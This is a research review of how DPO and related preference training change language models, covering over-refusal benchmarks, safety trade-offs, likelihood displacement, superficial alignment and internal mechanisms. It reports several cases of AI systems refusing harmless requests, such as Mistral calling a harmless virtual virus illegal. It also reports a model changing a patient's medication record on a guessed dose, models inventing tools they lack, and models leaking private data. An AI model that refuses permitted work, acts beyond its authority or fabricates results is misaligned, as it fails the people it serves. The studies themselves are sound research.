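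Tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest has 250 such prompts of ten types, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts in ten categories such as violence, privacy and self-harm, and researchers often use a harder subset of 1,320. One OR-Bench prompt asks how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes.

An example with invented figures shows why both harmful and harmless prompts are necessary. Before DPO, a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones. After DPO, it refuses 90 of the harmful prompts and 25 of the harmless ones. This looks like a large improvement on the harmful prompts alone, but a model that refuses everything would score 100 on them.

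The cost also depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up 1% of 10,000 requests, the model in the example would refuse 30 more harmful requests after DPO and 1,980 more harmless ones. (Most real harmless requests don't sound as alarming as test prompts, so the true cost would be lower.)

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell better recognition from a stricter policy. Suppose the model gives each request a danger score and refuses every request above some threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

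$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of harmful prompts refused, $F$ is the share of harmless prompts refused, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. In the invented example, $d'$ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.90, before DPO and 1.28 + 0.67, or about 1.96, after it. The model has become much stricter but hardly any better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

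Existing tests also miss some bad refusals. *Blind Refusal* (2026) points out that these tests count a refusal as false only when the prompt is safe. Refusing may also be the wrong decision when a user wants help getting round an absurd or unjust rule, even though that involves breaking a rule. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether a model becomes helpful once the user has explained a harmless purpose, which a single-prompt test can't show.

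### Training on safety pairs

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) measured all three for eight pretrained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They first trained each model with SFT on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Starting from that checkpoint, they used DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan, to train on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preference pairs with safety labels.

The table gives averages over the eight models. The HarmBench column shows the percentage of harmful prompts that produced an unsafe answer, so lower is better. The next two columns show the percentage of harmless prompts that the models refused. A language model scored helpfulness from 1 to 5 on a set of AlpacaEval prompts. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam.

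| Method | HarmBench, unsafe | XSTest, refused | OR-Bench, refused | Helpfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 59.0 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.9 | 54.6 |
| IPO | 26.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 58.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 3.2 | 49.9 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 57.7 |

DPO nearly eliminated unsafe answers to these prompts, but the models went from refusing one harmless OR-Bench prompt in fifty to refusing almost one in three. Both changes went in the same direction in all eight models. They are far too large to dismiss as a matter of style. (Refusing plainly worded harmful requests doesn't guarantee that a model will resist people who deliberately try to get around its training.)

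If every safe answer to a HarmBench prompt counts as a refusal, the $d'$ calculated from the averages falls from 2.3 before DPO to 2.1 after it with harmless prompts from OR-Bench, but rises from 2.0 to 2.3 with those from XSTest. These figures are rough, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different tests and the two curves may not have equal widths, but they suggest that DPO mostly lowered the threshold for refusing. Suan's figures are 2.9 with OR-Bench and 2.6 with XSTest, which would mean that its models did get better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

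The amount of over-refusal also varied between models. After DPO, Gemma 2 and Mistral gave unsafe answers to almost the same share of HarmBench prompts, 6.7% and 6.3%, but Gemma 2 refused 11.1% of the OR-Bench prompts while Mistral refused 45.4%. A large safety gain therefore doesn't require as much over-refusal as Mistral showed.

Part of the loss on MMLU probably has little to do with knowledge. DeepSeek 7B's score fell from 31.2% to 19.7% after DPO, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model may have refused some questions or not given its answer in the required format.

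### Why DPO may push too far

Cherednichenko and Klypa blame over-refusal partly on how DPO weights the pairs. At the start of training, all pairs have the same weight, even those on which the SFT model already strongly favours the safe answer. Their own preference loss uses the model's probabilities directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{P} = -\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + \tau\big)$$

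They set the constant $\tau$ to 1. If the chosen answer's log-probability is 5 higher than the rejected one's, the pair's weight is $\sigma(-6)$, or about 0.002, so the pair hardly affects training. A second term limits likelihood displacement by pulling each answer's probability back towards its value in the reference model. They observed this displacement with DPO, and it can make refusal training backfire.

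The explanation is plausible, but the weighting also brings back a length effect. A short refusal is usually more probable than a long harmful answer just because it has fewer tokens. Suan may therefore treat some pairs as already learned when the model has learned nothing about safety from them.

The comparison also favours Suan. Cherednichenko and Klypa used published default settings for the other methods but chose Suan's by trying several values on AlpacaEval, XSTest and a third test, then used the same three tests in the comparison. SFT and DPO had the same peak learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, although DPO normally uses a much lower rate than SFT. A lower rate for DPO might have kept much of the safety gain with fewer false refusals.

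Their experiment with beta gives another reason to measure usefulness alongside safety. With beta at 0.01, DPO damaged Llama 3.1's output so badly that its rate of unsafe answers became meaningless, since a model that writes nonsense rarely gives usable instructions for a crime.

### Do refusals follow wording or content?

OR-Bench prompts sound harmful but are not, so they can help show whether DPO taught the models to respond to content or to alarming words. The models refused about 32% of these prompts, up from about 2% before DPO, and gave a safe answer to about 95% of the harmful HarmBench prompts. Alarming wording therefore made them refuse more often than before, but they also used content, since models that responded only to wording should have refused most of the OR-Bench prompts. How much each mattered is uncertain because nobody matched the two tests for how dangerous the prompts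 sound.

For example, when asked about the virtual virus after DPO, Mistral called creating a harmless virus malicious and illegal, then repeated the refusal word for word. It copied the word "harmless" from the prompt without treating it as a reason to help. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites other research that traces many safety failures to models generalising too broadly from particular words or meanings.

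The training pairs can encourage a model to refuse harmless requests. If every prompt in a dataset is harmful, refusing is always a good way to lower the loss, and no pair penalises unnecessary refusals. The model can learn to associate the word "virus" with refusing, just as it can learn to associate bullet points with good mathematics. The obvious correction is to add harmless prompts for which the refusal is the rejected answer.

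### A case in which over-refusal fell

DPO doesn't always make models refuse more. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on safety data in Hausa, a West African language. They compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, using either 3,000 human-corrected examples or those 3,000 plus 7,000 machine translations. They used Gemini to judge the answers to 500 harmful and 200 ordinary prompts.

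| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Ordinary prompts refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected data | 100% | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT + DPO, corrected data | 100% | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, all data | 100% | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT + DPO, all data | 100% | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

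The scores for helpfulness and language quality run from 0 to 1. Every model, including the original, refused all the harmful prompts. But the original model wrote such poor Hausa that it often failed to engage with the question, so its perfect refusal rate was a sign of incompetence rather than safety.

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model how to refuse in fluent Hausa, and DPO taught it when to refuse. The table supports the first claim better than the second. After DPO, both models were close to the original on every measure, including the poor language. DPO may have reduced over-refusal simply by undoing most of what SFT had taught. All the models refused every harmful prompt, so the test could not show whether any had become better at recognising harm.

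### Teaching a model to admit that it lacks a tool

A model may also need to decline a harmless request because it can't carry it out. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that call external tools, such as a clock or a weather service. They wrote questions that each required one of 296 tools, then gave the model no tools in one test and only an irrelevant tool in the other. The honest reply was that the task was impossible. They counted inventing a tool or misusing the irrelevant one as a hallucination.

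Yin and colleagues applied DPO to ReCall-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct trained with reinforcement learning to reason before using tools. That training had doubled its score on tool-use tasks but made hallucinations far more common. They built two kinds of preference pairs for DPO. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen answer admitted it and the rejected answer made something up. When the tool was available, the chosen answer used it and the rejected answer evaded the task.

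| Model | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B with an added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given barely reduced hallucination, but DPO reduced it a lot. Replacing an invented result with an admission changes what the answer claims. But after DPO the model still hallucinated more than it had before reinforcement learning, and it lost nearly half of its tool-use gain from reinforcement learning.

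That loss is striking because one of the two kinds of preference pair was meant to prevent it. The score doesn't show whether the model declined tasks it could do or just used its tools less well. Measuring how often it refuses tasks when the right tool is available would distinguish between these. One DPO model is too little evidence to call the trade-off fundamental, as Yin and colleagues do, because a different mix of the two kinds of pair, or a larger beta, might do better.

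### Safety when a refusal is not enough

Refusing a risky request is often a poor solution for a model that takes actions. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. One task asks the model to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Another asks it to send firefighters to a burning building, where refusing could be dangerous.

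A language model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. Doing the task recklessly scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. Using tools to find a safe approach and then acting scores 3 on both.

Plaut ran DPO on four finished chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The training pairs came from half of the tasks, and the test used the other half. A different language model scored the test, so that the trained models couldn't do well just by matching what the labelling model rated highly. Before this training, Qwen2.5 7B guessed a new dose of metformin and changed the patient's record. After DPO on safety, it had learned to avoid this dangerous action without refusing the request. It left the record alone and asked the user to confirm the new dose and the medication.

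He then trained the safer models again with DPO, this time on helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Each $S$ is a safety score. For example, if the three models scored 2.3, 1.2 and 2.5, in the order they first appear in the formula, persistence would be 1.1/1.3, or 85%. The measured average was 84% at both values of beta. When helpfulness training came first, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training at a beta of 0.05, and 4% at 0.1. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would also make safety appear to last.

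Across all training runs, models that gained safety lost helpfulness in proportion, with a straight line explaining 77% of the variation. Training on the average of the two scores still produced a result near that line. The models did not learn to give safe and helpful answers reliably, even though the training data included such answers from GPT-5.1, whose attempts averaged about 2.5 or more on both scales according to one of the judges. The combined dataset was much smaller than the others, so a lack of suitable pairs could be the reason.

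### Truthfulness, bias, ethics and privacy

General preference data can also change behaviour that nobody was trying to train. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each model went through SFT and then, from the same checkpoint, either PPO or DPO. (This Li is not the one on the Arena's team.)

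Their headline figures average the results for PPO and DPO and compare them with the pretrained model. On this measure, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% and leaks of private information rose by 12%, while recognition of immoral acts improved by 31%. The results for each stage show that SFT caused most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness, and that DPO caused little of it.

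The results on stereotypes and ethics may also have a common cause. In the stereotype test, the model read a biased statement and said whether it agreed, so "yes" was the bad answer. In the ethics test, it read about an act and said whether the act was against human morality. All 983 acts were immoral, so "yes" was always right. A model that had merely become more likely to say "yes" would look more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that a tendency to agree explains the stereotype result, but it could equally explain the ethics gain. The models missed 56.8% of the immoral acts before any of this training and 40.3% after DPO. Because the test included no harmless acts, that fall doesn't show better moral judgement, just as a refusal rate on harmful prompts alone doesn't show better recognition of harm.

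The fall in truthfulness may not occur in larger models. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in models above 7 billion parameters, but Bai and colleagues found that RLHF on an earlier version of this kind of data improved large models' TruthfulQA scores, and that the improvement grew with model size.

The clearest harm from the preference stage was to privacy. In this test, the user gave the model a piece of personal information, stressed that it was private, and then asked for it. Leaks increased mainly after PPO or DPO, not after SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that preference pairs rewarding helpfulness made the models more willing to comply with the latest request, even when it contradicted an earlier instruction. Toxicity rose a little during SFT and fell slightly during the preference stage, but the net change was within the margin of error.

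## Which word probabilities change

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can therefore take a single answer and find the places where two models would have continued it differently. If nearly all of these places held words such as "However" or "Certainly", that would be good evidence that preference optimisation mainly changes how models write.

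### Ranking the trained model's words

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a simple way to find where training changes a model's predictions. The trained model answers a question, always taking its most likely token. At each position, the pretrained model ranks all the possible next tokens, given the question and the answer so far. A position is unshifted if the trained model's token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) applies the same test to reasoning models.

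Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 questions. Of the token positions, 77.7% were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly words that organise an answer or set its tone, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and the beginning of "Remember". Tokens stating facts were mostly at unshifted positions. In one example, the chat model names the Chihuahua and gives its weight and length, and the pretrained model could produce the same answer after the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

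Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment mainly teaches a model the language style of an AI assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. As further support, they gave strong pretrained models a prompt containing instructions and three example answers in that style. Without further training, these models matched or beat some finished chat models on their tests.

### What the shares leave out

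The fact that few word probabilities shift is weak evidence that only the style changes. Lin's list of stylistic words includes "cannot" and "sorry", which often mark a refusal, and a refusal is a change of behaviour.

The method also gives the pretrained model all the text the trained model has written so far. Suppose the trained model refuses a request in 200 tokens, and the only shifted token is the "cannot" near the beginning. The pretrained model would have helped, but given "I cannot" as the start of its answer, it continues the refusal. The method then counts a shift at only 0.5% of positions, although that one token changed the answer from compliance to refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports a real case in which starting an unaligned model's answers with a few words of refusal made it about as safe as an aligned one.

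Agreement at 77.7% of positions does not show that the two models would write similar answers. If the pretrained model wrote on its own, its text would diverge from the trained model's at the first disagreement, after four or five tokens on average if disagreements were evenly spread. It would then continue with a different answer, which the method does not examine.

Ranks also don't show changes in confidence. Suppose the pretrained model gives the correct digit in a sum a probability of 40% and a wrong digit 35%, and training raises the correct digit to 95%. The position counts as unshifted because the correct digit was already ranked first, but randomly sampled answers now contain it far more often. Ganguly's team found that DPO mainly made their models more consistent, and a ranking test could miss much of that improvement.

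None of Lin's comparisons isolates the effect of DPO or any other preference stage. Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and RLHF, while the other two comparisons (Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral Instruct) involve only SFT. The shares and lists of shifted words were similar in all three, so these figures don't show that preference training does anything SFT doesn't.

### How much a few words can change

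Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, inserted such words into a pretrained model's answers. They had noticed that pretrained models are usually uncertain at the positions where trained models differ from them. So they let a large pretrained model write until the probability of its most likely token fell below a threshold, took the next word from a much smaller chat model, and then let the large model continue. The small model supplied around 10% of the tokens.

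The table gives the percentage of GSM8K's school mathematics problems that each model solved.

| Family | Large pretrained model | Small chat model | Large pretrained model with words from the small one | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 10.0 | 25.5 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 6.7 | 63.8 | 74.6 | 85.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 18.8 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 14.1 |

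In one problem, 43 students try out for a basketball team and 26 are called back. On its own, Llama 2 70B immediately answered that 21 students were not called back. With "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's" inserted, it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

These results fit the claim that pretraining supplies the ability, since the combined models solved more problems than either of their parts did alone. The pretrained models' low scores probably also reflect trouble following the instruction. But the results count against treating the inserted words as mere style, because a phrase with no mathematical content, such as "So, let's", can determine whether the user gets a correct answer.

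*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In one version of the training, more than 83% of next-token distributions hardly changed, and in another more than 98%. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers gradually recovered the gain in reasoning, while inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers removed it. The experiment did not involve DPO, but it shows that the share of positions that shift is a poor measure of how much the shifts matter.

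The Qwen team also found that the type of word is a poor guide to its role. A word that looks like filler may begin a different line of reasoning. "The" was among the most common words at positions where probabilities shifted strongly, although in most places where it occurred they hardly shifted.

### Where DPO itself changes the probabilities

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, made the comparison that isolates preference training, between a DPO model and its own SFT checkpoint. Their model was a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through repeated rounds of DPO. At each position in its answers to 1,000 instructions, they estimated the KL divergence between the two models:

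$$D_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\text{DPO}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The divergence is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the next token, averaged over tokens drawn from the DPO model. It is zero if the models assign identical probabilities. It was highest in the first tokens of the answer and then fell, much as Lin's team had found when comparing pretrained and chat models.

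A small gap per token can still add up over a long answer. With invented figures, a divergence of 0.3 per token over the first 20 tokens totals 6, while 0.03 per token over the next 400 totals 12. So Qi and colleagues also tested what the early tokens contribute, by having the DPO model write the beginning of an answer and the SFT model write the rest. For a given total divergence, a reward model scored these answers higher than answers from a uniform blend of the two models. The early changes therefore raise the score more per unit of divergence, though the score may partly reflect style.

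In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained with DPO on pairs whose answers had been shortened. The model's length-controlled win rate was 21.45% before training and 24.90% after training on full answers. Keeping only the first half of each answer gave 25.19%, and keeping 40% gave 24.85%. Keeping a quarter gave 21.13%, slightly below the rate before training.

Qi and colleagues take this as evidence of shallow alignment, though the result for the shortest answers suggests that the opening words were not enough. The first half of an answer can also contain most of its content. In their example, which asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, the chosen and rejected answers both state their verdict in the first sentence, so a preference that shows early can be a preference for the right answer. DPO raised the win rate by only about three points even with full answers, so the differences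 between the results for 40%, 50% and 100% of the answer mean little.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tries to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest. A language model passes text through many layers, which combine information from different words, and a last layer then converts the result into a score for each possible next token. The researchers took a pretrained Llama 2 model and trained only this last layer to imitate the chat model's probabilities. They count whatever the layer can learn as superficial, because it can change the choice of words but not how the earlier layers process the text.

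| Test | Size | Pretrained | Last layer retrained | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, correct | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

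Retraining the last layer recovered all of the safety gain, about four fifths of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. A problem about the price of some pastries illustrates what it missed. The retrained model set out the steps as neatly as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, while the chat model gave the correct total of $694. A ranking test on the chat model's answer would count this difference as one shifted token, the 6 where the pretrained model would have put an 8, alongside shifts such as "To" and "Therefore".

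"Superficial" has a technical meaning here that covers more than style. It includes the whole shift from answering harmful requests to not answering them, which is a change in behaviour even if modifying the last layer can produce it. The test used only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the retrained model also refused harmless ones. Like Lin's first comparison, this one covers SFT and RLHF together, so it doesn't show which changes came from each.

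Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit the definition of superficial knowledge to what a single linear layer can extract. They trained only the last layer of Olmo 3 7B for GSM8K and found that other methods reached higher accuracy with much smaller changes.

### How much information brings out an ability

Their own proposal is to measure superficiality in bits. The complexity of a task, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with that model's help:

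$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program that can use those weights without counting them towards its length. The program must include, in compressed form, anything else it needs, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many hard tasks, a short program is enough to reach the target score once a pretrained model is available.

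For some tasks, the programs are very short. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), which is less information than a page of text, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much larger ones did little better.

Reaching a pretrained model's best score can take a much longer program. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K kept rising until programs reached about 6 gigabytes. After post-training (all the stages that follow pretraining), programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly helped, because the model could already do the task. Post-training also raised the best score reached with SmolLM3 from 58.4% to 82.8%. This suggests that post-training did more than make existing skill easier to use, although its data included training examples for GSM8K.

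The measure clears up part of the dispute over the hypothesis. Raghavendra's team argued against it because accuracy kept rising with more examples, while Zhou's team argued for it because a few examples improved performance a lot. Both can be right, since a program of a few hundred bytes may be enough for a good score, while a slightly better score may take megabytes. But the definition sets no length below which a change counts as superficial. The measured lengths are also only upper limits, because nobody can prove that a program is the shortest possible.

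This result also leaves the question about style open, because a short program can change behaviour a great deal. The 545-byte program turned a model that failed most of the problems into one that solved nearly three quarters of them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared pretrained models with finished ones, so their results don't show how much of the change came from DPO.

### How DPO can make the chosen answer less likely

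The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. This is called likelihood displacement, and it is common in practice. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 10% each, and training lowers these to 1% and 0.01%. The gap has widened, so the loss has fallen, but the total probability of all other answers has risen from 80% to about 99%.

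Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that the DPO loss can reach its minimum with nearly all the probability on answers that appear nowhere in the training data. Their proof assumes an idealised model that can adjust each answer separately, and data in which no answer appears in more than one pair. The loss is then lowest when every rejected answer has zero probability and every chosen answer has some, however little. A larger beta slows the shift towards this outcome but does not rule it out. Real training stops long before this point, and a real network can't adjust one answer without affecting others.

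That second fact explains why displacement is so common. If two answers are similar, an update that makes the rejected one less likely tends to make the chosen one less likely too. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), Yang, Jiang and colleagues give two examples from UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female." In the other, they are the same sentence about Dan getting a coke, except that the chosen one adds "the protagonist". They calculated the overlap for pairs held back from training and found that in 71.4% of them, lowering the probability of the rejected answer would also lower that of the chosen one. After DPO, the average log-probability of the chosen answers had fallen on these pairs. To counter this, they multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a number slightly below 1, which keeps the chosen answer more likely but narrows the gap between the two.

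### Where the probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this phenomenon likelihood displacement and studied where the lost probability goes. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

In their simplest experiment, a single prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token. They trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless alternative spellings such as "yes".

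The last layer of the network explains how this can happen. It stores a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Razin and colleagues show that when the chosen and rejected answers are single tokens $c$ and $r$, the log-probability of any other token changes in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_c - W_r)$$

plus an amount that is the same for all these tokens. Suppose, as an invented example, that each vector has two entries, one for negation and one for plainness. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), because "Never" is the more negative word. Multiplying this with each vector gives 2 for "Yes", 0 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training in this direction separates "No" from "Never", as intended, but it helps "Yes" most.

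For longer answers, similarity in the network's hidden states (the vectors it computes as it reads) plays the same role. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, Razin and colleagues score a pair by

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the two answers in a pair are more similar. The researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The log-probability of the chosen answers rose in groups with low scores and fell further as the scores increased. The number of words the two answers shared did not predict these changes.

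### Pairs of refusals that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. If only one was a refusal, the researchers marked it as the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one. Because these models already refused most of the requests, both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs.

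DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts. Training had made both refusals in a preference pair less likely, and some of their probability had shifted to answers that complied.

Razin and colleagues found several ways to prevent this. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores made the models refuse more than they had at the start. Adding an SFT term to the loss also stopped the fall, though it raised refusals less. Training on more varied, human-labelled answers from other models also avoided displacement. The model was the same in each case, which suggests that the cause was the pairs and how the loss treats similar ones.

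This is strong evidence against the idea that DPO changes only style. Two refusals of the same request make the same decision and differ mainly in wording, but training on such pairs changed whether the models refused. Cherednichenko and Klypa also ran DPO on safety data and saw refusals rise steeply. So the direction of the change depends on the data and can't be predicted from the label "safety training".

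Razin and colleagues point out that displacement may often be harmless in ordinary instruction tuning, since DPO usually improves models in that setting. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest that displacement may even be useful. They argue that when preferences depend on many qualities at once, DPO spreads probability over a wider range of answers, which makes the specific answers in the training data less likely. In their experiments, training that spread probability in this way was associated with better general instruction-following, while training that concentrated it was associated with better answers to knowledge questions.

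### Less varied answers

Most studies find that a model's answers become less varied after DPO, although one might expect the opposite if DPO spreads probability out. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of answers after each training stage of Olmo 3 7B. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, on 15 tasks from mathematics to story writing, converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between the vectors.

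The table shows the change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. The figures for the Think version cover only its final answers.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

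A third version, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept 93%. DPO therefore did not cause most of the loss in either of the first two versions. It removed about a tenth of the variety that remained after SFT in Think and more than a third in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Think having little variety left to lose. The DPO data also differed, since Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. On some mathematics and code tasks, DPO slightly increased variety.

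On story prompts, Think's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over the whole of post-training, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This is the reverse of what one would expect if post-training changed only how models write. A language model judging the stories preferred Think's to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

Some of the drop in variety came from models giving fewer different wrong answers, which is not a real loss. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among only the correct answers, on tasks where they could mark them. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so the correct answers had also become more alike. On one coding test, only 38% remained.

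Preference pairs may add to the narrowing because one answer must be marked as better even when both are good. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes several attempts to avoid this, including versions of DPO that allow ties between similarly good answers.

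## What changes inside the network

Besides comparing a model's word probabilities before and after DPO, researchers can compare the long calculation that produces them. Several papers that do this conclude that DPO is "shallow", but they use the word in different senses.

For each token it reads, a model keeps a hidden state, a long vector that every layer reads and adds to. The intermediate values in this calculation are its activations. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons:

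$$\text{added to the hidden state} = \sum_i m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = f(h \cdot k_i)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and neuron $i$ has two weight vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The key determines how strongly the neuron fires ($m_i$), and the value is what the neuron then contributes. The function $f$ lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into numbers close to zero.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of a text, such as whether it is toxic, from the network's activations. Its weights also define a direction in the activations that corresponds to more or less toxicity. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one model into another and check whether the output changes. This can show whether a particular part of the network affects what the model writes, whereas a probe can show only that information is present.

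### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium, a small pretrained model, less toxic. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments to recognise toxic ones, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose value vectors point in nearly the same direction as the probe. These neurons most strongly promote swear words and insults. Subtracting one such vector from the model's last layer reduced the average toxicity of its continuations from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

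Each preference pair consisted of two GPT-2 continuations of a sentence from Wikipedia, one normal (chosen) and one toxic (rejected). DPO on these pairs lowered toxicity to 0.208. There was no SFT stage, so the whole change comes from DPO.

DPO barely changed the weights. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic neurons kept almost the same keys and values but fired less, because tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to a consistent shift in the hidden state, away from the toxic neurons' keys. As an invented example, if $h \cdot k$ was 2 for a toxic neuron before DPO and the shift contributed −1.9, the neuron would now receive only 0.1.

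Lee and colleagues then multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, which would raise the 0.1 in the example to 1. Toxicity rose again to 0.458. They conclude that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

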